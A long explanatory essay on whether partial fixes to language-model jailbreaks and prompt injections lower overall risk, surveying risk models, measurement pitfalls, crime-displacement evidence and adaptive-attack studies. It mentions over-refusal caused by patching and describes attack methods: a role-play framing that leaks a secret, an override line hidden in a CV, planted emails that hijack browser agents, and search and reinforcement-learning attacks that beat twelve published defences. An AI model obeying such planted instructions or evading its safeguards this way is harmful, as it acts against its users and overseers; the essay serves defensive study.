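# Do partial fixes for language model vulnerabilities reduce overall risk?

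## Partial fixes and the three ways they can disappoint

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them to decline certain requests, such as help with breaking into a computer, and add other safeguards against misuse or hijacking. People keep finding ways past these safeguards. Developers usually respond with a partial mitigation, a change they expect to stop some, but not all, attacks of the same kind. They might retrain a filter, add safety training or block a command.

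A partial fix may stop the reported attack but leave total harm unchanged, or even increase it. The stakes have also grown. In June 2026, a disputed jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 led to what CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic suspended the model for all users.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

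A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a user past a model's safeguards. Suppose a restaurant tells its chatbot to keep the recipe for the house sauce secret. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks for the recipe, but when the customer asks for a short play in which a chef reads the recipe aloud, it writes the play and includes the recipe. The jailbreak is narrow if it reveals only the recipe, and universal if the same framing also reveals the supplier prices, the staff rota and most other things the chatbot was told to withhold. In serious settings, a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as hacking or biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which works only on requests that the company blocks as a precaution and that are very unlikely to do harm.

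In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions make the model act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter is both the user and the victim. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's primary user and an "indirect" prompt injection as an attack by a third party, often at the user's expense.

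The distinction affects what a fix can do, because a developer can watch a jailbreaker's account and close it, but someone who plants an email may not have one. Injections also become more dangerous as models gain the ability to act. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asks a browser agent (a model that can click, type and send messages) to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

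### Why a fix is rarely complete

Programmers can often remove the cause of a bug in ordinary software. SQL injection is the standard comparison. Many websites put what a visitor types into a form inside a command to a database, written in a language called SQL. If the site is badly written, the visitor can type something that the database treats as a further command, and so copy or alter everything in the database. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret the text as an instruction and programmers don't have to foresee each attack.

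David C argues that prompt injection probably has no such cure, because a language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can label the untrusted parts, or train the model to favour their own instructions, but the underlying mechanism still does not distinguish between the two. Flaws in ordinary software can also take a long time to fix. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few sites had dealt with it, and it took a decade of breaches to make better practice normal.

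Language models are hard to protect partly because their input is open-ended text. If a filter catches the phrase "ignore previous instructions", attackers can reword it in endless ways. Agents are even harder to protect because hostile text may reach them through calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts or any web page.

The behaviour is also learned, so there is no line of code a developer could delete to remove it. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result does not establish how long that prompt takes to find, which could be a minute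 or a year, so a partial fix can still help by making the search longer.

Deciding what to block is also hard. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories, from prohibited to benign, with two grades of "dual use" between them. A criminal and a tester hired by the target may both want code that exploits a flaw, and they may phrase their requests identically. They differ in who is asking and with what authority, which the text may not reveal. Researchers who write test questions have the same problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

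*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter running much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a sealed message that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open. The model runs long enough to open it, but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in the proof is contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for such filters, but leaves open how well a particular filter works against real attackers.

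A developer can sometimes completely prevent one consequence of a vulnerability without fixing the cause. If an agent has no means of sending email, no planted instruction can make it send one, but the agent also can't send email when its user wants it to.

### The kinds of safeguard

Developers usually combine several safeguards, on the reasoning that one may catch what another misses. They call this defence in depth.

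Two kinds of partial fix change the model itself. In the first, developers remove dangerous material, such as detailed attack methods, from the training data before training begins. A related technique, unlearning, tries to erase that knowledge afterwards. Much of the knowledge is also useful in medicine or defence, and a model may piece some of it together from harmless sources. The second kind, safety training, comes later. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer, until it declines harmful requests on its own.

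Other safeguards are placed around the model. System instructions are text that the developer supplies along with the user's words. For example, a developer might instruct the model to summarise a web page but never follow orders in it. Input and output classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read requests or answers and block those they score as harmful. Developers can patch a classifier quickly because they can retrain it without changing the main model, but users can sometimes evade it by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps. NIST also warns that these classifiers may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard. Developers can also limit a model's access to tools and data, for example by running it in a sealed-off computing environment or requiring a person to approve certain actions.

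The remaining kinds deal with users. Access control determines who may use which capabilities, through identity checks or a less restricted version for vetted researchers. With monitoring, the developer keeps and studies records of use to spot abuse that the instant filters missed and ban the accounts responsible. These measures depend on the developer running the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off its filters, and that the developer cannot patch the copies.

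### Measuring what a fix changes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated test conditions. The two rates can differ greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates generally count goals, and that a tester may count a goal as met if any one of many tries worked. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of success per try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, the number in one experiment they discuss, is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

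Now suppose a fix cuts the chance of success per try to 0.1 percent. The attacker then succeeds about 32 percent of the time over 392 tries, and again about 98 percent of the time over 3,920 tries. The developer could truthfully report that the same fix cut the risk by nine-tenths, by two-thirds or not at all, depending on how many tries it counts. In each case, the attacker now needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success.

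Scoring introduces its own errors. Often another model judges whether an answer counts as harmful, and its mistakes may affect the scores before and after the fix differently. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each of two systems. Both systems have a true success rate of 50 percent, but their measured rates average 46 and 60 percent.

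A static test replays a fixed list of attacks that predates the defence. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes their attacks to defeat it, so a good score on a static test may be weak evidence of how well the defence would resist such an attacker.

Three more terms describe what the success rate leaves out. A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks, usually called an over-refusal when the model itself declines. A residual failure is a harmful outcome that is still possible after a mitigation. Net risk is the total expected harm after a fix, including the effects of attackers switching methods, changes in what people expose to the model, and harm from the fix itself. Net risk is what developers ought to care about, but no single test measures it.

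### How a fix can disappoint, and why developers patch anyway

The most obvious worry is displacement, where attackers blocked from using one technique may turn to another technique, product or model. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still defeated some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. It also found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for harmful requests outside biology, the best-defended domain. How far displacement undoes a fix depends on what the alternative offers. For example, an attacker who needs something that only the strongest model can do gains little by moving to a weaker one.

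A fix can also do harm if it looks better than it is and somebody acts on that false assurance. Testing a defence properly means trying hard to break it, which is slow, and NIST observes that new defences often appear powerful but soon fail against attacks nobody had foreseen. A firm that believes it has solved prompt injection may also let its agent read strangers' email and pay invoices, and then even a smaller chance of hijacking can carry a larger expected loss. David C advises being wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may not belong in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

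Partial fixes can also hurt legitimate users. Frontier Model Forum warns that patching one vulnerability after another can make a model so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions. Anthropic deliberately sets its security classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely benign, which it calls a safety margin, because a looser setting would let dangerous requests through more often. In computer security, this can increase risk, because a blocked user might otherwise have found and repaired a flaw.

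Patching may still help because attackers have limited time and skill. NIST argues that adversarial testing can close off many routes and make an attack too difficult for would-be attackers. AISI has some direct evidence of attacks becoming harder. It tested two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Breaking the earlier system took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while breaking the later one took an expert more than 7 hours and required a new technique. AISI has broken every system it has tested, so the improvement was entirely in the time and skill needed. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in defending its product, concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", but holds that finding and fixing attacks quickly steadily increases the resources they require.

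Delaying an attack can be useful even if it eventually succeeds. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious users can practically exploit it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

However, hours of expert effort are a fair measure of deterrence only while the technique stays private. Once someone publishes a working universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it without having to discover it themselves. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks therefore has separate scores for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to use.

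### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Whether a partial fix reduces overall risk depends on the relative sizes of these effects. Risk models can identify the conditions under which blocking one route of attack lowers total harm, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about attackers. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single fix on a model, usually in a simpler setting than a commercial product with all its layers of protection.

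Red-teaming records, the logs of deliberate attack exercises, show that a failure is possible and roughly how much effort it took to find. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this "existence proof" from a measurement, which needs a defined set of attack goals and a consistent rule for success. Finding no failure is weaker evidence than finding one, since real attackers may have more time, money or luck than the testers. Case reports show what happened to fixes after deployment, but they cannot give a failure rate because fixes that work are seldom reported.

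Usage data could show how many legitimate requests a fix blocks and whether abusers gave up or changed methods. But a developer's logs won't show what people do after switching to a rival's model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that comprehensive logging raises privacy concerns.

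## Risk models: when blocking one attack lowers expected harm

A developer can write net risk as a short formula, even without knowing most of the numbers that go into it:

expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each one tries × chance of success at the effort they will spend × harm per success + harm caused by the fix

Most fixes aim to lower an attack's chance of success. That chance depends on how much money, time or skill the attacker is willing to put in, which varies between attackers. A fix can also change the other terms. It may deter some people from trying, or it may make the developer confident enough to open the product to more users, including attackers. The last term includes any legitimate work that the fix blocks.

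### Three routes and a thousand attackers

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and three jailbreaks work on it. Jailbreak A costs $50 to find and use, B costs $300 and C costs $14,000. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated prices of this order for real models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Of the 1,000 attackers, 500 can afford A, 300 of those can also afford B, and 10 can afford all three. Every attacker knows all three jailbreaks and uses the cheapest one that hasn't been blocked. Each attacker who succeeds does one unit of harm.

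| Routes blocked | Cheapest open route | Successful attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | A ($50) | 500 |
| A | B ($300) | 300 |
| B | A ($50) | 500 |
| A and B | C ($14,000) | 10 |

Blocking route A stops 200 of the 500 attackers and moves the other 300 to route B, so harm falls by 40 percent. A static test that replayed route A would show the attack's success rate dropping from 100 percent to zero. Blocking only B would look just as good on a test that replayed route B, but it would not reduce harm because nobody was using B.

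In this model, a fix prevents harm only by raising the price of the cheapest open route, and it stops only attackers whose budgets lie between the old price and the new one. There are 200 attackers with budgets between $50 and $300, and 290 with budgets between $300 and $14,000. The value of a patch therefore depends on which others are in place. Blocking B prevents no successful attacks while A is open, but it prevents 290 once A is blocked. A developer who judged each patch on its own would reject the patch for B, even though it is the more valuable of the two.

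Now suppose that blocking A leads the developer to offer the model more widely, and that the number of attackers grows in proportion. Three in ten still succeed, so successes exceed the original 500 if access grows to more than 1.67 times its original level (500 ÷ 300), and reach 600 if it doubles. The fix itself can also do harm. If access stays the same, blocking A prevents 200 units of harm from attacks, so total harm rises if the fix does more than 200 units of harm to legitimate users.

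The example assumes that attackers know every route, which real attackers don't, so it understates the benefit of blocking one. If 40 people had learned route B from a forum and knew no other, blocking B would stop them until they heard about A. The example also assumes that nobody finds new routes, which overstates the benefit. If someone finds a new $60 jailbreak a week after the patch, most of the 200 may come back.

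### Repeated attempts

Attackers often have to try an attack many times before it works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1 percent, 100 tries give a 63 percent chance. A fix that cuts p to 0.1 percent lowers that to about 10 percent, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries is back to about 63 percent.

Suppose a fix means an attack takes 1,000 tries instead of 100. If each try costs one cent, the total rises from $1 to $10, and hardly anyone gives up. But if the developer also closes an account after every ten failed tries, and opening a new one takes an hour, the same fix raises the time needed from about 10 hours to about 100, which is more than many people will spend. A narrow fix and a monitoring system can therefore work well together even when each looks weak alone.

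A partial fix can reduce the threat much more from an attacker who needs every attempt to succeed than from one who needs a single success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a rule that counts an attack on a request only if every attempt succeeds. That might fit an attacker who needs ten answers in a row and can't risk a refusal that draws attention. If each attempt works 90 percent of the time, all ten work 35 percent of the time. If a fix cuts each attempt's success rate to 50 percent, all ten work only about once in a thousand times, but an attacker who needs just one success in ten tries still gets it 99.9 percent of the time.

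### Averages over many requests

The formula above describes a single request. Tests average over many requests, and the average follows a different curve. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues studied "Best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small random changes to a prompt until one version works. They found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrank roughly as a power law, a × k^(−b), where k is the number of tries and a and b are constants that vary by model. Once the attack has succeeded on most requests, each tenfold increase in tries therefore cuts the share on which it still fails by about the same proportion.

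That is much slower than the formula predicts for any one request, where the chance that all k tries fail falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. The chance of failure does fall exponentially for each request, but a few requests have such low success rates that thousands of tries can fail, and these make the average follow a power law. The paper proves, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates near zero does too. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data, with success rising faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within the allowed number of tries, so there was no tail of very hard requests.

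Comparing fixes by first-try success rates can favor the wrong one when attackers are persistent. Suppose half the requests in a test set succeed 10 percent of the time per try and the other half 0.01 percent. The average success rate is 5 percent on the first try, 55 percent after 1,000 tries and 82 percent after 10,000. A fix that cuts the easy half's success rate per try tenfold lowers the first-try average to 0.5 percent but leaves the average after 1,000 tries at 55 percent. The same tenfold cut for the hard half has almost no effect on the first-try average but lowers the average after 10,000 tries from 82 to 55 percent.

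Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed such a reversal when they compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Simple random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated method on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. So that testers would not have to run thousands of tries, the researchers fitted a standard statistical curve, the Beta distribution, to the success rates of individual requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the average success rate at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

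*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Biroli tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests on small open models. The exponent, which would stay constant under a power law, rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 within a few hundred to a thousand tries. Halder and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that the curve turns exponential at very large numbers of tries. Biroli attributes this to small test sets, where after enough tries only the hardest request has much chance of having failed every time, so the average follows that one request. Biroli's curve, fitted to the first 100 tries, predicted the results at 10,000 more closely than the method of Feng and colleagues did.

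These curves are useful for comparing fixes, but they predict an automated judge's verdicts rather than harm. When people checked a sample of answers from one of Biroli's models, they agreed with only 14 percent of the main judge's harmful ratings and 79 percent of a stricter judge's. The curve kept its shape under both judges, but the absolute level of risk depended heavily on which judge was used.

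### Rare failures in ordinary use

Scale has a similar effect when nobody is deliberately retrying. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a team mostly from Anthropic, tried to predict the failures that appear only at the larger scale. They assign each prompt an "elicitation probability", the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For n prompts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

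1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 63 percent, although no single prompt looks dangerous. Blocking the worst prompt would make almost no difference.

Jones and colleagues forecast risk by measuring elicitation probabilities on a small set of prompts, fitting a straight line to the ten highest on a logarithmic scale, and extending the line. They tested this method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Predictions for the worst single prompt were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Low estimates are the dangerous kind because they give developers false confidence.

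The small and large sets came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. The forecasts can therefore help a developer judge whether a fix will hold as similar traffic grows, but they are of little use for judging whether it will hold against attackers who respond by writing different prompts.

Jones and colleagues also relied mostly on the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of full answers takes too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method adjusts a model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers often, samples from the altered version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it.

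Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests on a single try, and to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Innocent rewording could also change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a patch that works on the reported wording may be much less effective against paraphrases.

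### When layers multiply

The case for defence in depth relies on multiplying the miss rates of its layers. Suppose an attack has to get past two filters, each of which misses 10 percent of attacks. Together they miss only 1 percent if their failures are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss exactly the same attacks. In general, the pair misses a fraction 0.01 + 0.09r of attacks, where r is the correlation between the two filters' failures. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 percent, nearly four times the rate for independent filters. The rate can fall below 1 percent only if each filter tends to catch what the other misses, which a developer might achieve by training one on the other's failures.

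Two filters' failures can be correlated even if the filters have no connection to each other. Suppose 5 percent of attacks arrive in a language that neither filter handles, and on the rest the filters fail independently, each about 5.3 percent of the time. Each filter still misses about 10 percent of all attacks, and about 5.3 percent get past both, nearly all of them in that language. NIST describes a gap of this kind when it warns that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

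The average is even less informative when attackers adapt. Anyone who notices the language gap will send every attack through it, and the two filters will then stop almost none of them. The second filter still helps against attackers who can only guess, raising the average number of tries they need from 10 to 100 if failures are independent, and to about 27 at a correlation of 0.3. It also adds false positives, because the system blocks anything that either filter flags.

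### Gaining robustness to one attack and losing it to another

Unlike in the cases so far, blocking one route can change the others, as earlier research on image recognition showed. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied classifiers trained to resist perturbations, which are small deliberate changes to a picture. One type of perturbation alters every pixel very slightly, while another may alter a few pixels a lot.

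Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple task in which a classifier must choose between two labels using one strong clue and many weak ones. An attack that changes every clue slightly can reverse the weak clues together but not the strong one. An attack that makes one large change can reverse the strong clue but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists only the first attack, and one that relies on the weak clues resists only the second. They proved that, averaged over the two attacks, no classifier for this task does better than guessing.

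The trade-off was less extreme on real image sets, where training a model to resist several types of perturbation usually added 5 to 10 percent error compared with training against each type alone. The worst result came from handwritten digits, where a model trained against three types classified only 52 percent of images correctly under attacks that did not need gradients. The model had learned to mask its gradients, the signals that the testers' other attacks followed, so it seemed to resist all three types under those attacks. Later work has reduced the trade-off but not removed it. *RAMP* (2024) reports a training method whose models classify up to 53.3 percent of images correctly under all the perturbation types tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 29.1 percent on the harder ImageNet.

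The theorem concerns a toy task with numerical features, so it doesn't prove that language models face the same trade-off. But it does mean that a developer can't assume a patch for one route leaves the prices of the others unchanged. If the patch for route A lowered the price of route B from $300 to $60, most of the 500 original attackers would still get through.

### From red-team effort to residual risk

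The three-route example used invented numbers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure the real ones. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical assistant and a hypothetical novice with little relevant expertise and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

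The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps leading to that harm. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed. When a team member gets caught, the developer adds time to their score instead of banning them, because a ban would interrupt the test. The added time is based on a separate exercise that measures how long it takes to get a new account. The result is a curve relating time spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests answered.

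An "uplift model" turns this curve into a risk estimate:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer works out R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the assistant's uplift. (The printed formula for the no-assistant case reuses the curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently a slip, because the paper defines a separate one.)

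In the model, safeguards make misuse take longer. Suppose a novice using an unprotected assistant would make two requests a day and have a 10 percent chance of success after 60 requests and 30 days. If the red team's results imply that getting 60 requests past the safeguards adds 90 days, the novice reaches the same 10 percent after 120 days. How much this lowers risk depends on how many people would persist for 30 days but not for 120. An improvement that adds another ten days matters only for people who would give up between day 120 and day 130, just as blocking route A stopped only attackers with budgets between $50 and $300.

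The same reasoning explains why a quick patch can be valuable even when another jailbreak always exists. In the example, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time. A universal jailbreak that lasts one day therefore yields about three useful answers before the attacker has to search for another.

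Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates risk. Some of the assumptions do err in that direction. The model counts only the time that safeguards add to an attack, and leaves out the attacker's fear of being reported to the police. The red team may also tackle requests in whatever order is easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages.

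Other assumptions could understate risk. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but a well-publicised jailbreak may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. It also treats attempts as independent, which understates the chance that many succeed together because they share one published technique. This doesn't distort the average harm, since expected harms add up whether or not attempts are independent.

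The assumption that attackers keep making the same requests and simply wait longer also fails when safeguards are very strong. It implies that attackers would waste months on a useless tool and so be less likely to succeed than if they had no assistant. Real attackers would abandon the tool. A cautious developer should therefore estimate the chance of success for each length of time both with the protected assistant and without it, and use the higher figure.

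Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because attackers still need time to complete their projects. A developer who responds within one month, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access, can keep risk below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. If it attracted more attackers, risk would cross the threshold sooner.

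The authors describe their risk model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and limit it to harms that require many requests over days or weeks. It would not suit most prompt injections, because an agent that reads a planted email can forward a confidential file within seconds, long before a developer could respond.

### Whether attackers move

The analysis above depends on what blocked attackers do next. The three-route example assumes that they will switch to another route if they can. Criminologists have studied the same assumption for decades, because critics of crime prevention often argue that a burglar stopped by a better lock will just break into another house.

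Guerette and Bower (2017), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved in 26 percent of the 574 observations from those evaluations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, which tabulates results from the same review, reports that crime also fell beyond the protected area or target 27 percent of the time. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller accounting, less crime moved elsewhere, on average, than was prevented.

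Criminals who switch tactics or targets when a crime is blocked are most like jailbreakers whose attack has been blocked. Offenders switched tactics in 22 percent of the cases where researchers looked for it, and switched targets in 33 percent. After Swedish banks tightened identity checks, cheque fraud fell sharply, and there was no sign that offenders had moved to the other crimes they seemed likely to turn to.

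The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes such results to offenders' familiarity with certain places and methods, since learning new ones takes time and effort and adds risk. Committed offenders move to new targets more readily than opportunists, especially when a similar target is close by. The Center also cautions that researchers may miss some displacement, for instance when offenders turn to internet fraud or move into another police force's area.

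These percentages can't be applied directly to jailbreaking, because switching targets is easier for a jailbreaker, who can paste a published prompt into another company's chatbot in under a minute, than for a burglar, who has to learn a new neighbourhood. The reviews do show that total displacement shouldn't be assumed without evidence, and that assumption affects the example's result. If a quarter of the 300 people who could use route B gave up when A closed, successes would fall to 225. But committed attackers are the most likely to keep going and may also do the most harm, so the number of successful attackers can fall faster than the harm.

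### Other models as part of the counterfactual

An attacker can also switch to another product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the weakest model they can reach largely determines everyone's security. This is plausible, but FAR.AI measured how hard each model was to break and did not track whether attackers moved between models.

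In the three-route example, if a rival's model is just as capable and can be jailbroken for $50, blocking route A prevents no harm, because all 500 attackers can switch. If attackers are only a quarter as likely to succeed with the rival's model, the 300 who can afford route B stay, while the other 200 switch and succeed 50 times. Total successes fall from 500 to 350. A fix to the most capable model therefore tends to prevent more harm than the same fix to a model with many equally capable rivals.

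The estimated benefit of a fix depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two. A static baseline compares risk with its level at a fixed date, such as 2023, regardless of what other companies have released since. A marginal baseline counts only the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools already available. The marginal baseline comes closer to measuring what a fix changes today, but it can allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 2 percent, every developer can call its own contribution small, even though together they raise the risk by about 22 percent.

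According to the Frontier Model Forum, most large developers took rivals into account in some way as of June 2025. Meta asked whether a model enabled any harm that existing tools did not. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to reconsider their safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that their own safeguards stayed stronger than the competitor's. Google warned that some of its measures would have much less social value unless other companies adopted them too.

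Google's point follows from the numbers for the three routes. Suppose two equally capable models each have a $50 jailbreak and a $300 one. If only one developer closes its $50 route, it prevents no harm, because attackers can use the other model's. If both close it, they stop 200 people. But if each developer judged its patch only by what it achieves alone, both would leave the route open.

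## Tests in which attackers adapt to the defence

In the three-route example, a patch prevented harm only if it increased the effort needed for the easiest jailbreak still available. To measure whether a real patch does this, testers have to attack the patched system and keep changing the attack when it fails, but many published tests replay old attacks instead.

### How a static test produces a low number

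In AgentDojo, a widely used static test from researchers at ETH Zurich, an agent carries out ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as an office or a travel service. Some of the emails and files it reads contain planted instructions that follow fixed templates, and the tester counts how often the agent obeys them.

A low count of successful attacks may mean that the defence is strong, that the developer trained it on similar templates, or that newer models have learned to ignore that wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no defence added, followed AgentDojo's standard template in 0 percent of the paper's scenarios. Any filter placed in front of that model would also have scored zero, whether or not it worked. A program that wrote new instructions and revised them after each failure hijacked the same undefended model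 in 75 percent of scenarios.

Earlier research on image classifiers showed the same pattern. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven of them obscured the gradients that standard attacks follow, so those attacks could no longer find the image changes that would fool the classifier, even though such changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues then adapted their attacks and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

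The other two defences, which trained the classifier on freshly generated attacks, remained partly effective. With the better one, the classifier still labelled 47 percent of attacked images correctly. Adaptive testing can therefore distinguish defences that remove a weakness from those that hide it.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

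All the attacks repeatedly propose some text, score how close it came to working and revise the best candidates. They differ in how they revise. A gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to work out which words to swap. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to write proposals that score well. In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 tries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand for $20,000 in prizes. They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, rather than running all four kinds on every one.

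The attackers had more information than a stranger attacking a commercial product usually would. Gradient attacks need full access to the model's internals. The reinforcement-learning attacker could see the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, and it received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. When the search attack faced a filter, it received the filter's confidence score. The human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, although nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

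Two of the defences consist only of extra prompting. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against them, but the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. One successful type of attack presented the malicious action as a step needed to finish the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help.

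Even the 1 percent success rate owed little to the prompting. It was measured with Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, and the static attack succeeded only 5 percent of the time on that model without Spotlighting. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate from 30 to 28 percent. A third prompting defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks, but a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98 percent of the time.

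Defences that train the model on known attacks did no better. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against MetaSecAlign, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every tested case against StruQ, another defence against injections, and Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones, as earlier work on images had found.

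The search attack also got past three of four commercial or open filters more than 90 percent of the time when they guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro. It got past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time.

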